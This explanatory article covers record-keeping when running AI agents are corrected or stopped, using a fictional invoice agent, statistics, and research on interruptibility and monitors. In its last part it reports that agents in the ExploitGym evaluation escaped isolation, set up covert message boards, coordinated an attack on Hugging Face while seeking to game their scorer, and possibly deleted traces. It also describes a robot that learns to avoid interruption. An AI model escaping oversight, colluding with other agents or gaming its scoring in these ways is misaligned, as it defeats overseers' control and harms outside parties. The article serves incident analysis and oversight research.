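# Keeping a reliable record of what an AI system did when it is corrected while running

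## What is a correction during operation, and what record does it put at risk?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Agents make mistakes, and the people who use them often step in before the task is over. A correction is any deliberate change that a person or an automated guard makes to a running AI system, such as giving it a new instruction, taking away a permission or shutting it down.

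Corrections are now routine. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Meta runs alongside its coding agents. The researchers' classifiers found misbehaviour, such as endless loops or ignored instructions, in about 29% of roughly 42,900 sampled runs. When Meta ran the guard on half of its traffic for 15 days, the researchers collected 10,554 runs in which it intervened, more than once in just over half of them. People also interrupt agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a study by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that experienced users of the company's coding agent let it work alone for longer but interrupt more often during complex tasks.

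A corrected run is harder to learn from than an uncorrected one. The agent's behavior after the correction is partly its own and partly an effect of the correction, and an ordinary record doesn't separate the two. Some corrections also destroy evidence of what happened before them.

### An agent that pays invoices

A fictitious wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for £8,400 arrives from Marsh Packaging. The agent drafts a payment but copies the account number from the supplier register's entry for Marsh Packing, an unrelated firm. A supervisor who has the agent's work open on her screen types "check the account number". The agent looks at the register again, finds the right entry, changes the draft and pays Marsh Packaging.

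This is one run: one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to end. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, assembles its input, executes its tool calls (such as opening a register or moving money) and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. An error may therefore be the fault of the scaffold rather than the model, as it would be if the scaffold had cut long names short and both firms had come back from the register as "Marsh Pack".

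A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. When the agent drafts the payment, the context holds the wholesaler's standing instructions (the system prompt), the invoice, whatever the register returned and the model's own earlier output. The supervisor's message is added to this same text. A model's input has a maximum length, and an agent that works through invoices all day will reach it. The scaffold then shortens or summarises the earlier context so that the run can go on, which is called compaction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that in Claude Code the model summarises its own history, and the agent carries on with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter only later, which could easily include the fact that the register lists two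 firms with nearly the same name.

Before it drafts the payment, the model may write out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, such as which entry it picked and what it will do next. The transcript is the ordered record of a run's inputs, reasoning, outputs, tool calls and tool results. A log is any time-ordered record of events, including those kept by the bank, the network and the host machine. The transcript can disagree with other logs. It might end with "payment sent to Marsh Packaging" while the bank's log contains no such payment. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a flight-booking agent announces a booking and the check is whether the database contains a reservation.

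A snapshot is a saved copy of the full state of a run and its environment, from which someone can continue the run. If the wholesaler had a snapshot from just before the supervisor typed her message, it could restart the run from that point without the message.

### Would it have caught the mistake itself?

That afternoon the supervisor's manager wants to know whether the agent can work unsupervised. That depends on whether the agent would have noticed the wrong account before the money left, and the transcript holds only indirect evidence of this.

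Everything recorded before the supervisor's message is evidence of how the agent would have acted without help. If the chain of thought at the drafting step reads "compare with the invoice before sending", the agent was probably going to check the details. If it reads "details complete, send", the agent probably wasn't going to check them. Neither is proof, because written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Timing is also evidence. If the agent had already issued the payment call when the message arrived, and the scaffold was holding the call for approval, the agent had missed its last chance to correct itself before issuing it.

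The supervisor's message changes what the agent's later actions are evidence of. Nanda and colleagues describe an agent's next step as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the whole run so far and on any new input from the user. After the message, that distribution depends partly on the supervisor's four words. The second look at the register is therefore evidence only that the agent verifies account numbers when someone tells it to.

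Watching more closely also does not settle whether an agent needs correcting. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) examines a run of 56 actions in which an agent struggled for a long time with a bug in astronomy software, then fixed it without help. Three annotators labelled the points that called for an intervention. One at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. The researchers attributed this to a misreading of the task, discarded the labels and had the annotator start again. If someone had intervened while the agent was struggling, the run would no longer have been evidence that the agent could fix the bug alone.

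Corrected runs alone can make a correction look more effective than it is, as Meta's guard shows. About 91% of runs recovered after a single correction, as judged by a model that read the next 15 steps. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes any agent that was about to recover anyway. In a separate test, Nanda and colleagues let the guard detect and correct misbehaviour in some runs and only detect it in others. The guard found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks in the corrected runs and 18.6% in the others. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than "91% recovered" suggests. The two measures count different things, though, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. The researchers also noticed that some agents had already recovered when guidance arrived late.

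### What each kind of correction changes and erases

Typing a message is only one way to correct a running AI system. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for supervising long-running agents. A person can use it to redirect the current turn, rewrite the task definition or hand a half-finished task to a different model, and an automated manager also steers the agent when necessary. Other systems block actions or halt the run. The amount of evidence lost differs a lot between these kinds of correction.

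| Correction | What it changes in later behaviour | What earlier evidence it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | Later steps respond to the message as well as to the original task | Usually nothing directly, though a longer context can bring compaction forward |
| An edit of its context or memory | The agent continues as if the edited text were the real history | The original text, unless the scaffold keeps the old version |
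| A changed system prompt, permission or environment | The agent works under different instructions or with different options, possibly in other runs too | The old settings, and the old state of files and accounts, if nobody made a copy |
| An automated block | The agent receives a refusal in place of a result and may try another route | Little that already exists, but the tool's own log may lack the attempt, because the call never reached the tool |
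| A model swap or rollback | Another model takes over the task, or the run resumes from an earlier state | After a swap, which model took which step, if the transcript lacks labels; after a rollback, files and steps from later than the restored point |
| A pause | Little if everything waits; otherwise the agent resumes in surroundings that have moved on | Open connections, login sessions and short-lived data held by tools |
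| A stop or restart | The agent takes no further steps, or begins again without its earlier context | The contents of working memory, temporary files, running processes and log entries not yet on disk |

Edits do the damage that is hardest to notice, because they leave a clean transcript. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes that the execution traces of coding agents should be "interactive control surfaces rather than immutable records", in which users can modify, replace or reject individual actions. This is convenient for a programmer who wants to keep the good parts of a run. But if the supervisor had used such a tool to type the right account number straight into the agent's draft, the saved transcript would show the agent getting the number right the first time, unless the tool also kept the original.

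Many blocks are also messages, which makes them less clean than they look. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) uses an automated coach that reads along with an agent and chooses at each turn to pass, hint or reject. When the coach rejects a conclusion, it sends the attempt back with a diagnosis, and the run continues. Similarly, a payment filter that returns "refused" lets the invoice agent know that something is wrong. If the filter instead returns "account number does not match supplier", it also identifies the error, and the agent's next action is much weaker evidence of its ability to find the error itself.

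Some corrections are hidden from the end user. For example, Meta's guard influences the agent by inserting guidance into its conversation, but the user's view of the chat leaves that guidance out. A user who saves the visible chat therefore has a record of the agent's improved behaviour without the reason for it.

Routine context management can also remove a correction that was visible at the time. Compaction might summarize the whole episode as "account number verified, invoice paid", without mentioning the supervisor. Anthropic also describes a lighter form of compaction that clears old tool results from the context. In the invoice run, that would remove the register entry that the agent misread. The record need not be harmed if the scaffold stores the full transcript elsewhere, but the evidence is lost if it stores only the current context.

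### What happened, what caused it, and what would have happened otherwise

Asking whether the near-miss was the agent's fault and whether the supervisor prevented an accident combines three separate questions, each of which needs different evidence.

The agent drafted a payment to Marsh Packing, the supervisor typed a message, and the agent reopened the register and paid Marsh Packaging. Complete and unaltered logs can show this sequence of events.

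*What caused it?* The wrong draft and the change of account each need an explanation. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent handled its task, and the term makes no claim about a humanlike mind. Possible causes of the wrong draft include a system prompt that never asks for a check, a register with two easily confused names and the agent's failure to notice the difference. The supervisor's message could explain only the change of account.

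A log cannot show what an agent would have done without a correcting message, because that run never took place. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, treat this as a problem of causal inference and argue that observed runs can suggest where to intervene but cannot by themselves establish the effect of intervening. They therefore ran an experiment in a simulated shop. Each time a customer-service agent proposed a tool call, they chose at random whether a second model would review it first. With the small model GPT-5 nano as the agent, review improved the final result for order cancellations and item changes. For payment changes, the data were compatible with no effect. These results are averages over many runs, and even a precise average would not show what the invoice agent would have done that morning without the message.

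The last two questions can have different answers. The supervisor's message may well have caused the second look at the register, since it came immediately before and perhaps the chain of thought mentions it. But the money might not have gone to the wrong place without her message, because the agent may have had its own check two steps later.

Rerunning the case helps somewhat with this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model after unwanted behaviour, then later replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. It adds that a replay may not reproduce the misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. A good snapshot improves the reconstruction but does not reduce the randomness.

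### Who needs the answers

The wholesaler's developers mostly want to know the causes, because they have to decide whether to rewrite the system prompt or tidy the register. An evaluator who reports how often the agent pays correctly on its own needs an answer to the third question. If she counts this run as a success, the score includes the supervisor's work, but if she counts it as a failure, the agent gets no credit for a check it might have made.

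Investigators usually have to start by establishing what happened, and regulators want to know the causes as well. Ezell and colleagues cite the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they can reconstruct it, along with a root cause analysis.

The people who bear a loss also need the record. If the message had come too late and Marsh Packaging had never received its £8,400, it would have needed records held by other companies to show why. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes who can see what. The deployer, which operates the AI system and serves it to users, generally has access to all of the system's outputs but may choose not to keep the inputs, to protect users' privacy. A tool provider sees only the part that concerns its own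 service. Here, the bank knows about the payment but not about the supervisor's message.

Such records also expire. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations of its usage policies or where the law required it. A supplier that finds the gap when closing its quarterly books could ask for a transcript that no longer exists.

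## Why does a correction make it unclear what the system did on its own?

Even if the wholesaler keeps the full transcript, the bank's log and the supervisor's timestamped message, the manager can't tell from them whether the agent would have paid the right supplier without the correction. There are four reasons for this. First, the run without the correction never takes place. Second, the correction stays in the agent's context and affects the steps that follow. Third, supervisors choose which runs to correct, mostly ones that look bad. Fourth, a correction can affect later runs through memory or training, including runs that nobody corrects.

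### The run without the correction never takes place

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. For a given run, let D = 1 if someone corrects the agent and D = 0 if nobody does. Let Y(1) be the result the run would have with the correction and Y(0) the result it would have without it, where 1 means failure and 0 means success. Each run has both values, but the log only ever contains

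Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

In the invoice run, D = 1, so the second term drops out. The log shows that the money went to the right firm, so Y(1) = 0. The effect of the correction is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the agent would have sent the money to Marsh Packing and 0 if it would have caught the mistake on its own.

Agents catch many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents worked in browsers and desktop applications, and marked 1,403 errors. The agents resolved 725 of these, just over half, without outside help. In one run, an agent looking up a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. A watchful supervisor might well have typed a correction at step 4, and the record would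 then have suggested that the agent needed help to recover.

The agent's silence when the correction happens isn't good evidence either. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point where the agent visibly recognised its error; it carried on with the task and the error went away.

The rate also varies. Agents resolved about 55% of their errors in the desktop and browser tasks, but an agent built on GPT-5 resolved 33% in a separate set of web tasks. Some of that gap may be because the web runs lacked the original screenshots, which would have helped to confirm a recovery. An error also counts as unresolved if the agent had not fixed it by the end of the recorded run, even though it might have done so in a longer run.

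### The correction stays in the context

Each step depends on the whole run so far, so a correction can affect every later action, not just the next one. Suppose that an hour after the Marsh invoice, the agent receives a bill from Holt & Son, finds both "Holt & Son" and "Holt & Sons" in the register, and compares the account numbers before drafting anything. The earlier correction, "check the account number", is still in the context, so a reader can't tell from the transcript how much of this care came from the agent's own judgement.

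Earlier text in a model's context can have a large effect on later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models do worse when their context contains their own past errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved performance significantly, though on a task in which no step depended on the distant past. An edit that removes a mistake from the context may therefore improve later steps unrelated to it.

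A correction can also stay in the context after it is no longer clear where it came from. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Its scaffold summarised the history every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. False statements about the game sometimes got into the agent's goals and summaries, and could take a very long time to undo. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play, and the report names this critic as one source of the agent's fixations. Unless the scaffold recorded which instance each statement came from, a false statement in a later summary could have come from either the player or the critic.

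Deleting a supervisor's message afterwards doesn't undo its effects. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that early errors spread through the agent's context and the state of its environment, and the same is true of corrections. If the message leads the agent to rename the two Marsh entries in the register, the clearer names remain after the message is deleted.

A correction can also prevent the agent from learning something during the run. Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. If a supervisor always corrects errors before the agent can recover from them, the context won't contain those recoveries, and the agent may later look more dependent on help than it would have been without the corrections.

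### Supervisors choose which runs to correct

The wholesaler's agent handles 1,000 invoices in a month. The supervisor corrects it in 60 runs. Of the 940 runs she leaves alone, 10 end with money in the wrong account. How often would the agent have failed if nobody had corrected it?

The 10 failures are certain. The 60 corrected runs are the unknown part, and it makes no difference how they ended, because they ended with her help. If q is the share of them that would have failed without it, the failure rate is

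(10 + 60q) / 1,000.

| Share of the 60 corrected runs that would have failed | Failures in 1,000 runs | Uncorrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0% |
| The same share as in the other 940 runs | about 10.6 | about 1.06% |
| Half | 40 | 4.0% |
| All | 70 | 7.0% |

The log alone therefore shows only that the rate is between 1.0% and 7.0%. The range is six percentage points wide because she corrected 6% of the runs. If she had corrected half of them, it would be 50 points wide and nearly useless.

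The supervisor steps in when she sees a wrong name on her screen, so without correction those runs would probably have failed far more often than the rest. Excluding them and reporting a failure rate of 10/940, or 1.06%, amounts to assuming the second row of the table, where fewer than one of the 60 corrected runs would have failed. That assumption would be reasonable if she picked runs at random.

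10/940 is the agent's failure rate only in the runs that this supervisor leaves alone. That rate depends on how many bad payments she spots in time, as well as on the agent. If she had also spotted the 10 bad payments in time, she would have corrected 70 runs, the other 930 would contain no failures, and the same calculation would give the same agent a failure rate of zero. The range would be 0% to 7.0%.

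The wholesaler can estimate q more directly by re-running the corrected cases from a snapshot, with the supervisor's message left out, than by borrowing a value from elsewhere. Duan and colleagues' agents left 48% of their errors unresolved, which would give 3.9%, and the GPT-5 agent's 67% would give 5.0%. I would not put either figure in a report to the manager, because paying invoices differs from browsing, an unresolved error doesn't always ruin the task, and the supervisor may have corrected some runs that contained no error.

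### Corrections can outlast the run

The range of 1.0% to 7.0% holds only if the 940 runs were free of the supervisor's influence. But many agents can save notes for later. If the agent writes "compare account numbers with the invoice" in a notes file after the Marsh episode, and the scaffold loads that file at the start of each new run, those runs will count as uncorrected although they begin with her advice. If the 940 runs would have produced 25 failures without the note instead of 10, the upper limit is 8.5%, not 7.0%.

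If a system is still learning, a correction can also change how it behaves later. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended to teach it this, but its learning algorithm treated the human's interventions as part of the task.

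Orseau and Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's own behaviour. After a history h, the probability that the agent takes action a is

θ · I(h) · πINT(a|h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a|h).

Here π is the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), and πINT is the policy that the interruption imposes (for example, "stop moving"). I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ caps how often interruptions take effect. θ starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if the bias from interruptions vanishes in the long run, so that its own policy becomes as good as the best policy in a world where nobody would interrupt it again.

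In a small example from their proofs, an agent can repeat a safe action that earns 0.9 each time, or take an action that earns 1 but leads to a place where the operator interrupts it at least half the time. An interrupted step earns nothing, and each step into the future halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, the riskier course is worth 2 and the safe one 1.8. With interruptions, the riskier course is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that maximises its reward under interruption always takes the safe action. Because it then never goes where the operator would interrupt it, its log contains no interruptions, even though they caused its behaviour.

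Whether interruptions bias what a system learns depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimated values, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where γ discounts the future and the maximum is over all possible next actions. Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forces it. The interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates but leave Q-learning's unbiased in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it update on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

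Their proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite set of situations that the agent visits repeatedly. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, are as easy to make safe. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses these methods, so the safety result for Q-learning may not apply to the invoice agent.

Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data doesn't solve the problem. An Alignment Forum post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives a counterexample. The operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters a certain state, then deletes the whole episode. The remaining data make it look as though a particular action never leads to that state. The agent comes to prefer this action and so is interrupted more often. The wholesaler would make the same mistake by reporting 10/940.

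The problem also affects models that only make predictions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns against simply retraining a model on recent data when people have already acted on the old model's scores and so changed the outcomes. If the wholesaler trains next year's agent on this year's successful transcripts, the new agent may check account numbers without a supervisor's involvement. That would be the new agent's own behaviour, but it would not be evidence that the old agent would have done the same.

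### Two playthroughs of Pokémon Blue

Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the Pokémon agent and streamed its play live in 2025. During the first playthrough, he was still developing the scaffold and changed it as difficulties arose. The agent finished the game after 813 hours. He then started a second playthrough with a fixed scaffold, which the agent finished in 406.5 hours.

The second playthrough took half the time of the first, but it is hard to say why. According to *Gemini 2.5*, it used a later version of the model. Its prompt included an instruction to act as a completely new player and disregard prior knowledge of the game, which seems to have prevented some false beliefs but may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge. The routes also differed, because only the second playthrough went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional area that is probably the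 hardest dungeon in the game.

Changing only the scaffold can greatly change how many actions a model takes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of test tasks for AI assistants. On the easiest level, the model averaged 15.8, 10.1 or 6.1 actions, depending on the scaffold.

Zhang's help with the boulder puzzles is an example of a correction made where the agent was having trouble. Victory Road, a late dungeon, has four of these puzzles. The agent solved two unaided but was making slow progress on the other two, so Zhang added a tool, another instance of Gemini with a prompt written for boulder puzzles. Leaving out the puzzles where it had help would give the agent a score of two out of two, but the record shows only that it would have solved between two and four of the four without the tool.

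The second playthrough shows how well the later model played with the finished scaffold when nobody made further changes. It doesn't show what would have happened in the first playthrough without Zhang's changes, because it had the results of those changes from the start. The report calls the second playthrough "fully autonomous", but this only means without a person, since the scaffold includes an automated critic. Gemini itself also wrote most of the prompts for the tools, so not all of the added help came from Zhang.

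### When the change causes the misbehaviour

An agent may get credit for someone else's work, as in these examples, but it can also get blamed for it. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary.

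Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI as saying that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's code review and that xAI had reversed it. Ezell and colleagues use the case as an example of an incident caused by a system prompt. Anyone who saw only the replies might have looked for the cause in the model's training instead.

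The replies stopped within hours, which fits xAI's account. But that account comes from the company whose prompt was at fault, and Platformer reports that someone deleted many of the relevant replies. In another answer, Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the death toll of the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covered this, xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible.

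Even with the altered prompt, the model itself may have been partly responsible for its answers. A different model might have followed an instruction about South African politics without applying it to a question about baseball. Judging this would require the exact wording of the altered prompt and, ideally, the model's answers to the same questions under the old prompt.

### Warnings that make themselves look wrong

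Hospitals have had this problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure never falls and the warning is counted as a false alarm, so better treatment makes the model appear less accurate.

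Some invented numbers show how far off the statistics can be. A model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment 40 of the 100 would have had the crisis, but treatment prevents 30 of those cases. The records show 10 crises among 100 warnings, so the model appears to be right 10% of the time when the true figure is 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive the correction:

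P(D without the model | A) = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A).

D is the crisis, A is a warning, and CE(M) is the model's effect on the crisis rate among all patients, here −30/1,000. The formula gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40. In the simulations, once a model's warnings had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured value fell about 65% below the true value, although the model's real accuracy had not changed.

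If the model influences doctors only through its warnings, patients without a warning have the same outcomes they would have had without the model, just as the 10 failures among the 940 invoice runs are real failures. The difficulty is again in the group where someone acted, because the formula needs an estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate assumes there is no unmeasured difference between treated and untreated patients, which the data cannot confirm. Ansari and colleagues also consider withholding warnings from randomly chosen patients, which would give data unaffected by the warnings but could put those patients at risk. That objection is much weaker for an agent working on simulated invoices.

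A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of transplant patients with lung failure, so the hospital doesn't offer them a form of life support that might have saved some of them. They die, and retraining on those deaths lowers the predicted chance to zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment while doing harm, and that a loss of accuracy may be a sign that the model is helping.

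The clinical model corresponds to the automated guard, and the patient to the agent. If the guard steers agents away from failure, its correct warnings will look like false alarms. If it instead halts every agent it predicts will fail, and its operators count each halted run as a failure, it will appear never to be wrong. In both cases, operators can learn little from the record about how well the guard predicts failure until someone separates the runs in which it acted from those in which it only monitored.

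### Does it matter if someone is always watching?

The wholesaler might reply that it has no plans to run the agent without a supervisor. Its suppliers care whether the agent and the supervisor together pay the right account. If all 60 corrected runs ended well, together they failed in 10 of 1,000 runs. The wholesaler can count those failures from the log without guessing how the corrected runs would have ended without correction.

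This is right when the decision is whether to carry on exactly as before. In that case, the relevant number is the failure rate of the agent and supervisor together, and an estimate of how the agent would do alone adds little. People already judge the model and its scaffold as one system, and a supervisor who is always present can count as another part of it.

However, supervision rarely stays the same. According to Digital Watch's summary of Anthropic's study, experienced users let a coding agent work alone for longer. The supervisor may also go on holiday or have twice as many invoices to check. Two agents could both have the record above even if, without correction, one would have failed in none of the 60 corrected runs and the other in all of them. Over the next 1,000 similar invoices without her, the first would fail 10 times and the second 70 times. If she instead gets tired and misses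 10 of the 60 corrections, the first agent's failures would stay at 10 and the second's would double to 20.

Interruptions can also make a system behave worse under supervision. The warehouse robot that stays indoors causes its operators no trouble, but it leaves the boxes outside to get wet. If the operators judged it only by its behaviour under supervision, they might conclude that it was bad at carrying boxes, when their interruptions had taught it to stay inside.

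## What was missing from the record when investigators studied agents that had been stopped?

The wholesaler has a full transcript of one agent being corrected once. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, investigators at OpenAI had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done over several days. By then, staff had already rebuilt a service that the agents used, stopped the remaining runs and wiped some of the machines.

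The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some got around both limits, used an internal service that supplies software packages as a message board, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, often because their tasks were impossible.

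METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, but METR had not read it beforehand and did not check its claims. METR depended on OpenAI for its data, and OpenAI could redact METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

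### A repair that emptied the message board

Agents gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, and on-call staff who looked into an alert the next day advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July.

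The rebuilt service started without the agents' earlier messages. Some survive elsewhere, since OpenAI's report quotes one from 12 May. But METR saw no board messages sent between 26 June and 6 July, and only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI assured METR that this gap contained no critical steps. Even so, METR could not compare how the agents behaved before and after the correction.

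That comparison would have been useful because evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again and began to exchange messages by a different method. This looks like a response to the correction, but the research model behind most of the activity may have brought the habit from training. According to OpenAI, it had trained during weeks when agents already had an improvised message board and internet access. The agents on 8 July were not continuing an old conversation from the service, because the rebuild had erased it.

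The new board is also not good evidence of what agents do when someone tells them to stop communicating, because the rebuild was a security repair. OpenAI reports that the people leading its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

The two reports give different times for the first message on the new board. OpenAI's table of events puts it at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and METR puts it at about 23:00. According to METR, the agent that founded the board had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could leave entries on the service, and it made several tests before it wrote an entry meant for other agents. OpenAI may have counted the first test as a message, in which case both times are right. To tell a test from a message, an investigator needs the text of the entry and preferably the chain of thought behind it.

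### Runs that ended together

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning.

METR does not know why the agents stopped. It suspects that some outside process killed them, because they came from batches with different start times and METR saw no discussion among them of budgets about to run out. It did not examine the ends of these transcripts to confirm this, and some transcripts were missing their endings. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for the time when the agents stopped.

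Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. This was a very effective but unlabelled correction if a person or an automated guard had ended the runs, and an accident if they had crashed. The agents might also have partly given up on their own, because METR notes that the attack had turned up little that would help them trick the scorer. METR didn't know which runs had been ended from outside, so it couldn't set them apart and check whether the remaining agents were giving up too. It also couldn't tell whether the agents would have got the scores they were aiming for, because most of them probably never had a chance to submit an answer.

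Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. To the agents, this correction looked like a series of failed requests. One agent attributed an error to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Its decision is evidence of how it handles an outage, but nobody knows how it would have responded to a message saying "you are not allowed to do this".

### The containment of 20 July

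OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also reimaged the machines they knew were compromised, replacing the disk contents with a clean copy, and started to rebuild the database and storage.

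Some evidence survived because OpenAI saved it in time. METR's copy of the message board dates from 20 July and contains entries up to 19 July. OpenAI also preserved files from an outside account the agents had used for storage. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after a break-in there. This was how OpenAI connected the two cases. If the responders had deleted the files, they might have lost one of the best clues to what the agents had done.

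OpenAI's report does not mention anyone copying the machines' disks before they were reimaged. A copy could have held temporary files, command histories and other traces that were never recorded in a transcript.

One entry in OpenAI's table shows how easily a record can omit who took an action. It lists a "cleanup" at 17:11 on 19 July and the deletion of software environments and storage volumes that agents had created, but not who or what was responsible. The entry comes 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs, and the entries around it describe what agents were doing. If agents did the deleting, they may have been hiding their work or just tidying up. If responders did it, it was a correction and is not evidence of the agents' intentions.

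The containment also cut off access to the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model afterwards, so METR could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. This was a reasonable precaution because the model had just broken into another company. OpenAI has since built a new test for this kind of behaviour, but METR could not put the original model back into the same situation and watch what it did.

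### Which transcripts the investigators saw

OpenAI gave METR about 285 transcripts, about 80 at first and roughly 200 later. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of known intrusion steps, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This kind of search works best for agents whose part in the attack is already recognisable.

METR checked how complete its set of transcripts was by drawing 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could trace only three of these to a transcript it had. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them, which suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

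For METR's last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript dated 7 to 13 July that came from the research model or GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and contained the address of the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set, and brought the total to about 1,300.

The larger set of transcripts showed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept coming up on the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR had assumed it meant a phase of a joint project. METR had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. With most of the transcripts available, it could match almost any message to its author and found that the names were usually consistent.

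The second search was also limited, because it left out agents that never used the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. These agents were not typical, since OpenAI found that agents with hard tasks and large allowances for reasoning were more likely to end up on the board. The chance that a newly started agent would join an attack must be far lower than 90%, but calculating it would require the number of agents that never found the board, which METR's report does not give.

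### Gaps inside the transcripts

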